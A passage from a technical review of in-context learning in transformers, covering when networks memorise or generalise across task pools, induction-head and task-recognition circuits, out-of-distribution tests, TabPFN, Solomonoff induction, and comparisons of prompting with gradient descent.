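Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss is for the memorising solution than for the generalising one. $K$ is the complexity of each solution, which they estimated by compressing its code and data as far as possible. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were fitted to the networks' predictions.

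Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with every step, and when it overtakes the complexity term, the network begins to memorise. Setting the two equal gives the time of the crossover:

$$s^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding tasks delays the crossover because it raises the complexity of memorising and reduces its advantage in loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a pool that doubled the numerator and halved $\Delta L$ would delay the crossover by a factor of 16. If $\Delta L$ becomes small enough, the crossover time can approach infinity. On this account, the diversity threshold is the pool size at which the crossover falls beyond the end of training.

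With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula predicted transformers' behaviour very well across pool sizes and training lengths, including combinations left out of the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance in their predictions. Transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, which the fit represented as a smaller penalty for complexity. These results are strong evidence about when networks switch between memorising and generalising, but they don't show what changes inside the networks. The formula also assumes a link between compressed size and difficulty for a transformer, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe as a crucial limitation.

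They dispute the label "non-Bayesian" used by Raventós and colleagues, because a learner can be Bayesian and still choose the generalising solution if its prior favours simple solutions over complex ones. This argument depends on an independent measure of complexity, since almost any behaviour would count as Bayesian if the prior could be chosen freely. They also dispute the conclusion about large pools of tasks. When a network had to infer the mix of colours in an urn from a series of draws, they found that it drifted slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity, and made no lasting move towards the generalising solution. That task was not regression, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

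*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing, without fitting any constants, for a problem mathematically the same as the urns. Each document consists of words drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. After $t$ words, of which $c$ were "ball", the generalising solution gives "ball" a probability of $(c+1)/(t+K)$. This rule is almost linear in the counts and is the same for every topic, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on $D$.

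Memorising $D$ topics with a vocabulary of $K$ words requires estimating $D(K-1)$ probabilities. After $n$ training words, an ideal learner's average loss exceeds that of the memorising solution by about $D(K-1)/2n$. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, reducing this excess to 0.01 takes about 800,000 training words, and doubling the number of topics would double that requirement. Trained transformers needed a roughly similar number of training words to memorise. The generalising solution can therefore come first simply because it requires learning less.

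### Four circuits for predicting Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) identified four strategies in transformers trained on a finite set of such chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind these strategies in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Physical Review X). They trained two-layer transformers on 1,024-step sequences from ten-state chains and varied the number of chains in the training pool.

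The sequence A B A C A B A illustrates the strategies. It contains four As, two Bs and one C. The first three As are followed by B, C and B, in that order.

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalising** | Predicts A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7 | Predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with 1/3 |
| **Memorising** | Recognises a stored chain by its state frequencies | Recognises a stored chain by its transitions |

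A network can predict from state frequencies by attending evenly to the context and averaging the states there, which is roughly what happens at the start of training. To generalise from transitions, it uses what Gibson and colleagues call a statistical induction head. An ordinary induction head copies one continuation, but this version attends to every position that follows an A and averages the states there, which are B, C and B.

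The memorising circuit, which the researchers named the task recognition head, begins like an induction head by recording the previous state at each position. A feed-forward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average is a task vector, a summary of which chain produced the sequence. The last feed-forward layer combines it with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers swapped in the task vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain. They got similar results in networks that memorised from state frequencies.

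Early in training, the loss plateaus while the network predicts from state frequencies. An induction head needs two changes, attention to the previous state in the first layer and matching in the second, and either alone is nearly useless. Gibson and colleagues calculated that small regularities in the data encourage both changes. For example, random chains return to the state of two steps earlier slightly more often than chance, which makes attention to the previous state mildly useful. When they removed this regularity, that attention grew more slowly at first, as the theory predicted. Once both changes are large enough, the loss drops sharply.

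### Two diversity thresholds

After the plateau, the network memorises if there are fewer than about 94 chains and forms an induction head if there are more. Gibson and colleagues attribute this lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorising takes longer as the number grows. The circuit that develops faster contributes more to the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. *Differential learning kinetics*, an earlier study of a different task, had already described memorising and generalising as largely independent processes with different speeds.

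Near the threshold, some networks formed an induction head fairly early and others never did, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Two interventions gave stronger evidence. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. A limit on storage can't explain this, because the architecture and capacity stayed the same. Speeding up memorising, by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain in use, raised the threshold tenfold.

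An upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, does seem to depend on storage. Between the two thresholds, the induction head develops first but is transient, because memorising eventually achieves a lower loss and replaces it. The delay before this happens grew approximately as $1/(7000 - K)^2$, where $K$ is now the number of chains. Going from 3,000 chains to 5,000 would make the delay four times as long, and at 7,000 it would become infinite. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the fraction of chains that the networks memorised, was about 5,000.

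To find what set the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network with only the task recognition head. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction cut the limit by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that builds the task vector made almost no difference. Retrieving thousands of different sets of transition probabilities was harder than telling the chains apart.

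The same circuit can also generalise. When the pool of training tasks was very diverse and the task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities, the stripped-down network learned to read the probabilities from the context, without an induction head. Finding a task vector in a model therefore does not prove that the model can only recognise tasks it has stored.

### Generalising as an early stage of memorising

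Transience can occur without competing circuits or attention. Turnbull and Simon, in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. A kernel machine is in effect linear regression on a very large set of features of the whole prompt. These features are fixed in advance, so training cannot build circuits. The machines still generalised first and memorised later.

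Transformers learn simple functions before complicated ones. The memorising solution can be written as a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. Its degree-one term applies the average of the training tasks to the query. When that average is zero, the main degree-three term is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$. This is the same weighted sum that one step of gradient descent produces, and with long prompts it comes close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms pull the estimate towards individual training tasks, so a transformer that has learned only the terms up to degree three generalises.

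Suppose a learner trained on the pool with slopes +1 and −1 sees one example and estimates the slope by multiplying the example's answer by a fixed number $c$. Its average squared error is $1 - 2c + 1.25c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0.8$. For an answer of 0.5, it estimates a slope of 0.4, exactly the ridge estimate, even though it was trained on only two slopes. This is because the best $c$ depends on the training slopes only through their mean and variance, which are 0 and 1, as in the normal distribution. A more flexible learner can reach the memorising solution by replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve that turns 0.5 into 0.96.

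On this account, variety matters because it makes the pool's statistics resemble those of a normal distribution. A large random pool has such statistics automatically, but a small pool can be designed to have them too. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks, each with three coefficients, so that the tasks averaged zero and varied equally in all directions. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not begun to memorise them after a billion training prompts.

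They also tested 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. All the pools had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, but they differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random pool, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then memorised the tasks. With 30% of the usual excess kurtosis they memorised later, and with no excess kurtosis they generalised until the end of training. Since the number of tasks was the same each time, it cannot be the only factor that decides whether a transformer memorises or generalises.

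### Where the two accounts conflict

Gibson and colleagues attribute generalising and memorising to different circuits that compete to control the output. Turnbull and Simon instead describe a single function that training fits in increasing detail, and they regard generalisation as underfitting. Their results with kernel machines show that transience alone isn't evidence of competing circuits, but they don't show that transformers lack such circuits. The experiments with swapped task vectors and slowed learning are direct evidence that transformers trained on Markov chains have them.

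The tasks also differ. In regression, the generalising solution is close to a low-degree part of the memorising solution, so it is a natural stopping point. Turnbull and Simon expect something similar in other kinds of in-context learning but have not shown it. For Markov chains, a useful test would change the finer statistics of the pool while keeping the number of chains constant. If this moved the lower threshold as much as slowing the induction head did, a race between circuits would be an incomplete explanation.

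They also predict different outcomes for much longer training. Gibson and colleagues expect generalisation to last indefinitely above the upper threshold, because the network cannot store enough chains for memorising to be worthwhile. Turnbull and Simon expect that, given unlimited training prompts, their fixed-feature learners will eventually memorise any finite pool, even the four carefully chosen tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise conclude that a sufficiently expressive model must eventually memorise if data and training time are unlimited.

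Much of this disagreement is about capacity. The theory of kernel machines puts no limit on how much detail the learned function can contain, whereas a two-layer transformer has a fixed number of weights. Both predictions could be right if generalisation lasts only when the pool of training tasks is too large for the network to store. A larger network would then need a larger pool, as already happened with the small transformers trained on regression. The evidence that generalisation can be permanent is still indirect, because the figure of 7,000 chains comes from extrapolating delays measured in finite runs. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would usually predict a delay that grows very fast but stays finite, which is hard to distinguish from one that becomes infinite.

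### Why the thresholds do not carry over to text

Neither 2026 account was tested on a model trained on text. Such a model's training data has no list of tasks, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. The numerical thresholds can't be transferred to such a model either, because they depend on the size of the network, the kind of task and the training settings. Turnbull and Simon's explanation would also require comparing text with a normal distribution of coefficients, which no one can do yet.

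Tasks also appear very unevenly in text, some millions of times and others once. A model could memorise the common ones and still rely on its context for the rest, and the image experiments with moderately skewed data produced such a mixture when training stopped early. Singh and colleagues came closest to testing language when they replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it later declined, and sooner than with images. But the prompts were still lists of items and labels, and each item kept its label throughout training, whereas words in ordinary text have no fixed labels. Singh and colleagues suggested that small language models trained for unusually long could lose in-context learning in the same way, but they did not test this on a language model.

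## How well trained in-context learners handle unfamiliar tasks

The experiments on task diversity used new tasks that closely resembled the training tasks, such as another linear rule or another Markov chain. A harder test of generality is to give a trained in-context learner a kind of problem absent from its training. The results of such tests seem to conflict. A transformer trained only on handwritten digits could learn to sort pictures of clothing, but another, trained on straight lines and on waves, could not fit the sum of a line and a wave.

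### From digits to clothing

Kirsch and colleagues built their training tasks from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. To make task $k$, they multiplied the pixel values $x_i$ of every image by a random matrix $A^{(k)}$ and shuffled the ten labels $y_i$ with a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$:

$$D^{(k)} = \left\{\left(A^{(k)}x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(y_i)\right)\right\}$$

The matrix replaces each pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels, so a person would see only noise. The permutation might give every 3 the label 7 in one task and the label 0 in the next. Recognising digits is therefore of little use, and the network has to work out from the examples which inputs belong together and which label each group has.

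Kirsch and colleagues distinguished three phases in what the network learned as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, the network memorised them. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, the examples also helped on new random transformations and on entirely different image collections. For comparison, they trained a plain classifier that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size, whereas a transformer that learns from the examples doesn't have to store the tasks.

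They then tested the digit-trained transformer on clothing (Fashion-MNIST), cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST), colour photographs (CIFAR10) and house numbers (SVHN). The table gives its accuracy on the 100th image after it has seen 99 labelled ones. Random guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Transformer | Online gradient descent | VSML | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new transformations | 74% | 70% | 79% | 25% |
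| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 51% | 68% | 28% |
| KMNIST | 53% | 38% | 55% | 18% |
| CIFAR10 | 19% | 15% | 24% | 12% |
| SVHN | 15% | 10% | 17% | 11% |

Online gradient descent here means that an ordinary network adjusts its weights after each example. VSML, an earlier in-context learner, reuses the same weights in many places, a restriction that favours general solutions. The transformer performed fairly close to VSML without this restriction. On the clothing task, it did as well as a transformer trained on clothing.

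The comparison with gradient descent somewhat favors the transformer, because gradient descent normally passes over the examples many times and here it used each one only once. The results on photographs and house numbers are also barely better than guessing, partly because 99 examples are very few for such images when the learner starts from scrambled pixels. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from a network pretrained on photographs, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%, even though the transformer itself was still trained only on digits. Its learning procedure worked on photographs too, but it needed better features than it could build from the prompt.

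### Memory as the limit

Kirsch and colleagues attributed the LSTM's poor results to its small memory. An LSTM's memory is a vector of fixed length, while a transformer's memory grows with the prompt because the transformer stores key and value vectors for every example in every layer. Kirsch and colleagues varied the size of several architectures and found that learners with equally large memories performed about equally well, even when their numbers of weights differed greatly. Doubling the length of an LSTM's memory vector roughly quadruples the number of weights, so a large memory requires much more computation.

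In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the size of a model's intermediate vectors limited learning more than the number of weights did. This gives some support to the LessWrong essay's objection that a model with frozen weights has only those vectors to learn with. Kirsch and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, which is still difficult in context.

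Broad training also made the general solution harder to find. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau, so networks trained on too many tasks had learned almost nothing when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and using the same label order in part of every batch removed it, apparently because the network could first memorise something easy and build on that. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that natural language may contain easy sub-tasks that help in the same way.

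Other researchers have since found similar transfer with more naturally varied data. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, a transformer was trained on image collections from nine domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, and then classified images from a tenth. Training on many small, varied collections worked about as well as training on one very large collection, and sometimes better. However, the images first passed through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so the tenth domain was new to the transformer but not necessarily to the pretrained network.

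*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes a transformer that receives a set of points and has to generate more points from the same distribution. The training data contained no curve shaped like a smiling mouth, but when the points in the context formed one, the transformer generated new points along it, which it could not have done from training statistics alone.

### Lines, waves and their sums

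In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) reached a much more negative conclusion. They used Garg and colleagues' transformer and training method, but mixed two classes of functions in the training data. In one experiment, half the prompts used linear functions with 20 nonzero coefficients, and half used linear functions with only two. After 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients, the network did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone, so it needed almost no extra examples to choose the right class.

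On rules with about four nonzero coefficients, the predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks. This suggested that transformers might be able to combine the classes of function they have learned. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on two kinds of function of a single number, straight lines and cosine waves. The network predicted each kind well. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, except when one contributed so little that the other alone nearly fitted the examples.

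The sum of a line and a wave is not hard to learn. It has three unknowns (the slope of the line and the height and frequency of the wave), and a statistician who knew the formula could fit it to a handful of points. But a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only lines and waves would also fail, because it would give the sum zero probability. The result therefore reflects the narrow training more than what transformers can do. Panwar and colleagues' transformers did succeed on families of functions absent from their training once they had trained on enough different families, whereas the training here included only two.

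Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about a hundred of the billion training prompts would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes.

### Fitting the wrong kind of function correctly

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated what a transformer computes when it fails in this way. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on quadratic functions (linear functions of the squared inputs) and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two classes. Given enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its own training class fitted to the examples by gradient descent. The error of the transformers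 trained on linear and quadratic functions also peaked at 20 examples, as is typical of least squares with 20 inputs.

Suppose a learner that can only fit lines through the origin receives examples of $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly around zero. Positive and negative inputs of the same size have the same output, so the best slope is zero. As examples accumulate, the learner's prediction approaches 0 for every query. This is the best fit among lines through the origin, but it is useless for predicting $x^2$.

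A transformer trained on all three classes did about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best of the three specialised ones. To explain this choice, Wang and colleagues analysed an idealised learner whose training tasks form several clusters. The weights $\tilde\pi$ that it gives to two clusters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after seeing the examples satisfy

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp\left(\Psi_{\mu} + \Psi_{w}\right)$$

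where $\pi$ is each cluster's share of the training data. $\Psi_\mu$ measures how much better the prompt's inputs match cluster $\alpha$, and $\Psi_w$ how much better the answers do. This is Bayes' rule again, and it favours the familiar task with the lowest error even if none of them is right.

The test functions included square roots, cubes and the sum of a linear and a quadratic function. Among the specialised transformers, the one trained on small neural networks did best on every function. Wang and colleagues present their results as a limit on in-context learning, but this result also suggests a way to overcome that limit. Neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a transformer that has learned to fit them in context can approximate many functions it was not trained on.

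Wang and colleagues also questioned a common argument for task learning, which is that language models can classify text even when meaningless strings such as "foo" and "bar" replace the labels. They trained small transformers on a similar task in which a linear rule assigned the labels. After training on enough different labels, the networks could use new ones, but they failed when the rule became quadratic, even if the right label appeared in the prompt. Success with new labels is therefore much weaker evidence of task learning than success with a new rule.

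In the same study, Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, was given the task of sorting words into ten classes by a random linear rule applied to their word vectors. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, though it did much better when it could copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. The rule was learnable, since a GPT-2 network trained on this task could apply it. But the rule has nothing to do with what the words mean, so the failure is weak evidence about new tasks expressed in language.

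### Why clothing was the smaller step

The positive and negative results are consistent once we consider what stayed the same during training. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on functions that all had one of two forms, then tested on functions of other forms. The number of tasks does not explain the difference in results, because they drew a new function for each of a billion prompts.

In Kirsch and colleagues' tasks, the appearance of the inputs and the meaning of the labels changed from task to task, but each task had ten groups, and inputs from the same group tended to resemble one another. Scrambled pictures of shirts and shoes also have this structure. For a network that receives random mixtures of pixels, these pictures differ less from the training data than a tilted wave differs from an untilted one, although a person would probably say the opposite.

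The two groups also judged success differently. Kirsch and colleagues looked for accuracy that rises with more examples, and 62% on clothing images easily meets that standard. Yadlowsky and colleagues looked for a curve that follows the points closely, and by that standard 15% on house-number images would be a clear failure.

Broadening training to include more unusual tasks has mixed effects. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a training distribution with heavier tails, meaning more extreme tasks, helps a model select the right task when test conditions change, but makes it generalise worse if training data are limited.

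A model can also handle an unfamiliar task by dividing it into familiar ones. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, proved a bound on the error for tasks that are absent from pretraining but can be solved by a plan whose steps are present. The invented rule that turns "lemon" into "nomel5" is such a task, because it combines spelling backwards with counting letters. Errors add up across steps, so long plans need very reliable steps. The theory assumes that a suitable plan exists, and it requires intermediate results, whereas the networks trained on lines and waves had to answer at once.

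### TabPFN and real tables

TabPFN, the network that predicts missing entries in tables, is the most successful attempt to deliberately broaden the training tasks. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. A program makes the synthetic training tables by sending random noise through a random graph of causes and effects. The links can be small neural networks, decision trees or simple functions such as sines. Some points in the graph become the table's columns, and another becomes the answer to predict. Hollmann and colleagues added missing values and other common defects to the tables, so the network learned to handle these without special rules.

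TabPFN was compared with other methods, including CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.94 in classification and CatBoost 0.75, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. After both were tuned, the scores were 0.95 and 0.82. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN also beat a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

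TabPFN is the best evidence that a forward pass can contain a learning algorithm that is useful in practice and works well beyond its training data. But its designers chose the synthetic training tables to resemble real ones, so a real table is much closer to TabPFN's training data than the sum of a line and a wave was to the training data of Yadlowsky and colleagues' network.

Later versions, including *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* (2026), mainly handle larger tables. The latest is *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) from Prior Labs, the company that develops the series.

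| Version | Released | Maximum rows | Maximum columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 leads TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, where in-context learners of this type now hold most of the top places. TabPFN-3.5 is 84 Elo points ahead of Google's TabFM, which means it wins about 62% of direct comparisons between the two.

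In-context learners are weaker when the test rows differ systematically from the examples. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study in which Prior Labs took part, compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, including three in-context learners, one of them an earlier TabPFN. The in-context learners led on small tables and on tables where the test rows were a random sample. They lost to conventional methods when the test rows came from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the examples. They also lost on tables with more than 100,000 rows, but two of the three did not run on those, so the study gave them the score of a simple random forest. On clinical data, conventional methods did as well as in-context learners, according to *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

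Prior Labs responded by putting more realistic grouped tables into the synthetic training data of version 3.5. It also enlarged the network and changed how the network encodes numbers. In the company's own tests, the new version matched the best conventional methods on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows. Carefully tuned neural networks still led on the full sets of grouped, time-ordered and large tables. The developers achieved the improvement partly by training the model on the kind of problem that had caused trouble, a step that a fully general learner would not need.

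### Training on random programs

Solomonoff induction, with its prior over all computer programs, defines the ideal prediction for the broadest possible training distribution. Let $U$ be a computer that can run any program, and let $\ell(p)$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. The probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

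The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then $M(xa)/M(x)$. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101, a 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 010101 followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If there were no other programs, the next symbol would be 0 with probability 0.999. Solomonoff proved that if the shortest program for the true source has $K$ bits, the expected squared errors of all predictions sum to at most $K \ln 2$. For a source of 100 bits, this is about 69, so the errors must eventually approach zero.

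*Learning Universal Predictors*, a Google DeepMind study, trained networks on the outputs of random programs, which were written in a language with seven instructions and run for up to 1,000 steps. Larger networks did better. Transformers trained on these outputs also improved slightly on 15 tasks that were not in training, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. This is modest evidence for the paper's suggestion that the networks learned universal strategies. One likely reason the improvement was small, which the paper acknowledges, is that random programs rarely produce anything like the tasks people care about. In separate experiments on simpler data, transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs did better.

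Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how badly an imperfect copy of such a predictor can do. Suppose the trained predictor's average loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above the best possible, and a task has prior weight $w$. The total squared error on that task is then at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

For a task with a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 22 if the predictor is exact, but about 11,000 if $\eta$ is only 0.01. Li and Teng proved that errors of this order can occur. Averaged over all tasks in proportion to their weights, the extra error is still only about as large as $\eta$. A predictor could therefore have an excellent average loss even if it guessed at random for thousands of steps on a rare task, because that task comes up so seldom. The bound describes the worst case, though,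 not what trained networks typically do.

### What "general" can mean

No amount of training or computing power would produce a learner that succeeds on every task. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, and the examples give the answers to three of them. Of the 16 possible rules, exactly two fit the examples, and they give different answers for the fourth input. If all 16 rules are equally likely, any prediction for that input is right half the time. The same reasoning applies to larger problems, so a transformer, gradient descent and a coin toss are equally accurate on inputs outside the examples when accuracy is averaged equally over all possible rules.

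This is a simple version of the "no free lunch" principle. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and lead to failure in others. An average that weights all these rules equally is not a sensible target, since almost all of them have no pattern. Solomonoff induction instead gives more weight to rules with short programs, but no predictor that a computer can run learns every computable pattern.

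Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence follows an exact rule, yet the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. A trained transformer is also a program, so one can construct such a sequence for it, at least up to the length of its context. Solomonoff induction is exempt only because no computer can run it.

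Anyone who claims that a learner is general has to specify which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. It is fairer to compare the learner with standard algorithms than to judge it on all possible tasks, because gradient descent on a neural network also relies on assumptions that happen to suit much real data. On the image collections that Kirsch and colleagues tested, their transformer was at least as general as gradient descent with one pass over the examples. The transformer trained on lines and waves was much less general than an ordinary neural network, which could fit the sum of a line and a wave if it had enough points.

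## Whether pretrained language models behave like gradient descent or Bayesian inference

Unlike TabPFN and the regression networks, language models are trained on text rather than on sets of examples, so they may learn from a prompt differently. To test the two theories, researchers give a language model examples in a prompt, separately apply gradient descent or Bayesian inference to the same examples, and compare the results.

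### In-context learning as hidden fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights $W_0$. When gradient descent trains this layer, each training input $x_i$ changes the weights by $e_i x_i^\top$, where the error signal $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer's output was. For a new input $q$, the trained layer outputs

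$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)\,q = W_0\,q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then applied the same equation in reverse. Without the softmax, the output of attention for a query vector $q$ is

$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\,q$$

Here $x'_i$ are the vectors of the example tokens, and $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ represents what attention computes without examples in the prompt. The examples therefore act like a change to the weights, and the paper calls the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

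However, an error signal compares a prediction with the right answer, and the equation doesn't require the value vectors to do this. The rewriting works even for random weights, as does the identity that Dherin and colleagues later proved, so only experiments can support the claim.

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models from before 2023, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in a model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. To make fine-tuning as similar as they could to reading a prompt, they took one training step per example, in the order of the prompt, and changed only the matrices that compute keys and values.

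| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The similarity in the second row is a cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random changes scored almost exactly zero on both this measure and the rank correlation, so a cosine of 0.19 is well above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees.

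The agreement on corrected errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because prompting gave the smaller model the right answer on about 76% of all test items. Prompting and fine-tuning also produced widely different accuracies. On one set of film reviews, prompting raised the smaller model's accuracy from 71% to 93%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 74%.

### Untrained models score as high

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison for the smaller model and added one with random weights. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so any similarity to fine-tuning cannot come from a learned algorithm. Across five datasets, the cosine between the changes in attention output averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On a measure of how attention to the query's own tokens changed, the trained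 model scored higher on average (0.22 against 0.15), though not on every dataset.

They also found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues computed the cosine, which was that they scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose the output without examples is a vector $z$ of length 1, and that prompting and fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector of length $\sqrt{3}$. Both new outputs have length 2. After scaling, each change equals half its random vector minus half of $z$. The shared $z$ term gives the two changes a cosine of 0.25 even though the added vectors are unrelated, and this is higher than either average in the original study. Without the scaling, the trained model's average over all six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

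The structure of a transformer also gives reason to doubt that the forward pass imitates ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes an early layer using error signals from later layers, but in a forward pass an early layer receives nothing from later ones. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which every layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from its own error. This raised the cosine from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low, and they could not rule out that the variant did better only because it made larger updates.

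### The argument from order

Shen and colleagues tested the stronger of their two hypotheses, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in any pretrained model, not just in one with suitable weights.

Full-batch gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. They therefore cannot be running full-batch gradient descent, either on their own weights or on a smaller model inside them.

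Shen and colleagues compared how much the order of examples affects in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, eight news items labelled by topic, in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across these prompts than across versions of the model fine-tuned on the examples in different orders. Results were similar for GPT-J (2021) and Qwen-7B (2023).

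Deutch and colleagues reply that processing one example at a time is an easy way to make gradient descent sensitive to order. Suppose a model has a single coefficient that starts at zero, both inputs are 1, the answers are 0 and 1, and the step size is 0.5. A single step on both examples moves the coefficient to 0.25 in either order. Separate steps move it to 0.5 if the answer 1 comes last and to 0.25 if it comes first.

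The LLaMA-7B experiment partly addresses this reply, because it included two variants of gradient descent that process the examples in small batches, and these were also much less sensitive to order than prompting was. But the training ran for 200 passes over the examples, with measurements every 20 passes, and sensitivity fell as training went on. The single pass in prompt order that Dai and colleagues proposed could be considerably more sensitive.

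### Weights and output probabilities

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For vectors of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference is only weak evidence that LLaMA computes something else, because many different matrices can perform the same computation. For example, rotating the coordinates in which the network stores its vectors would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing what they compute.

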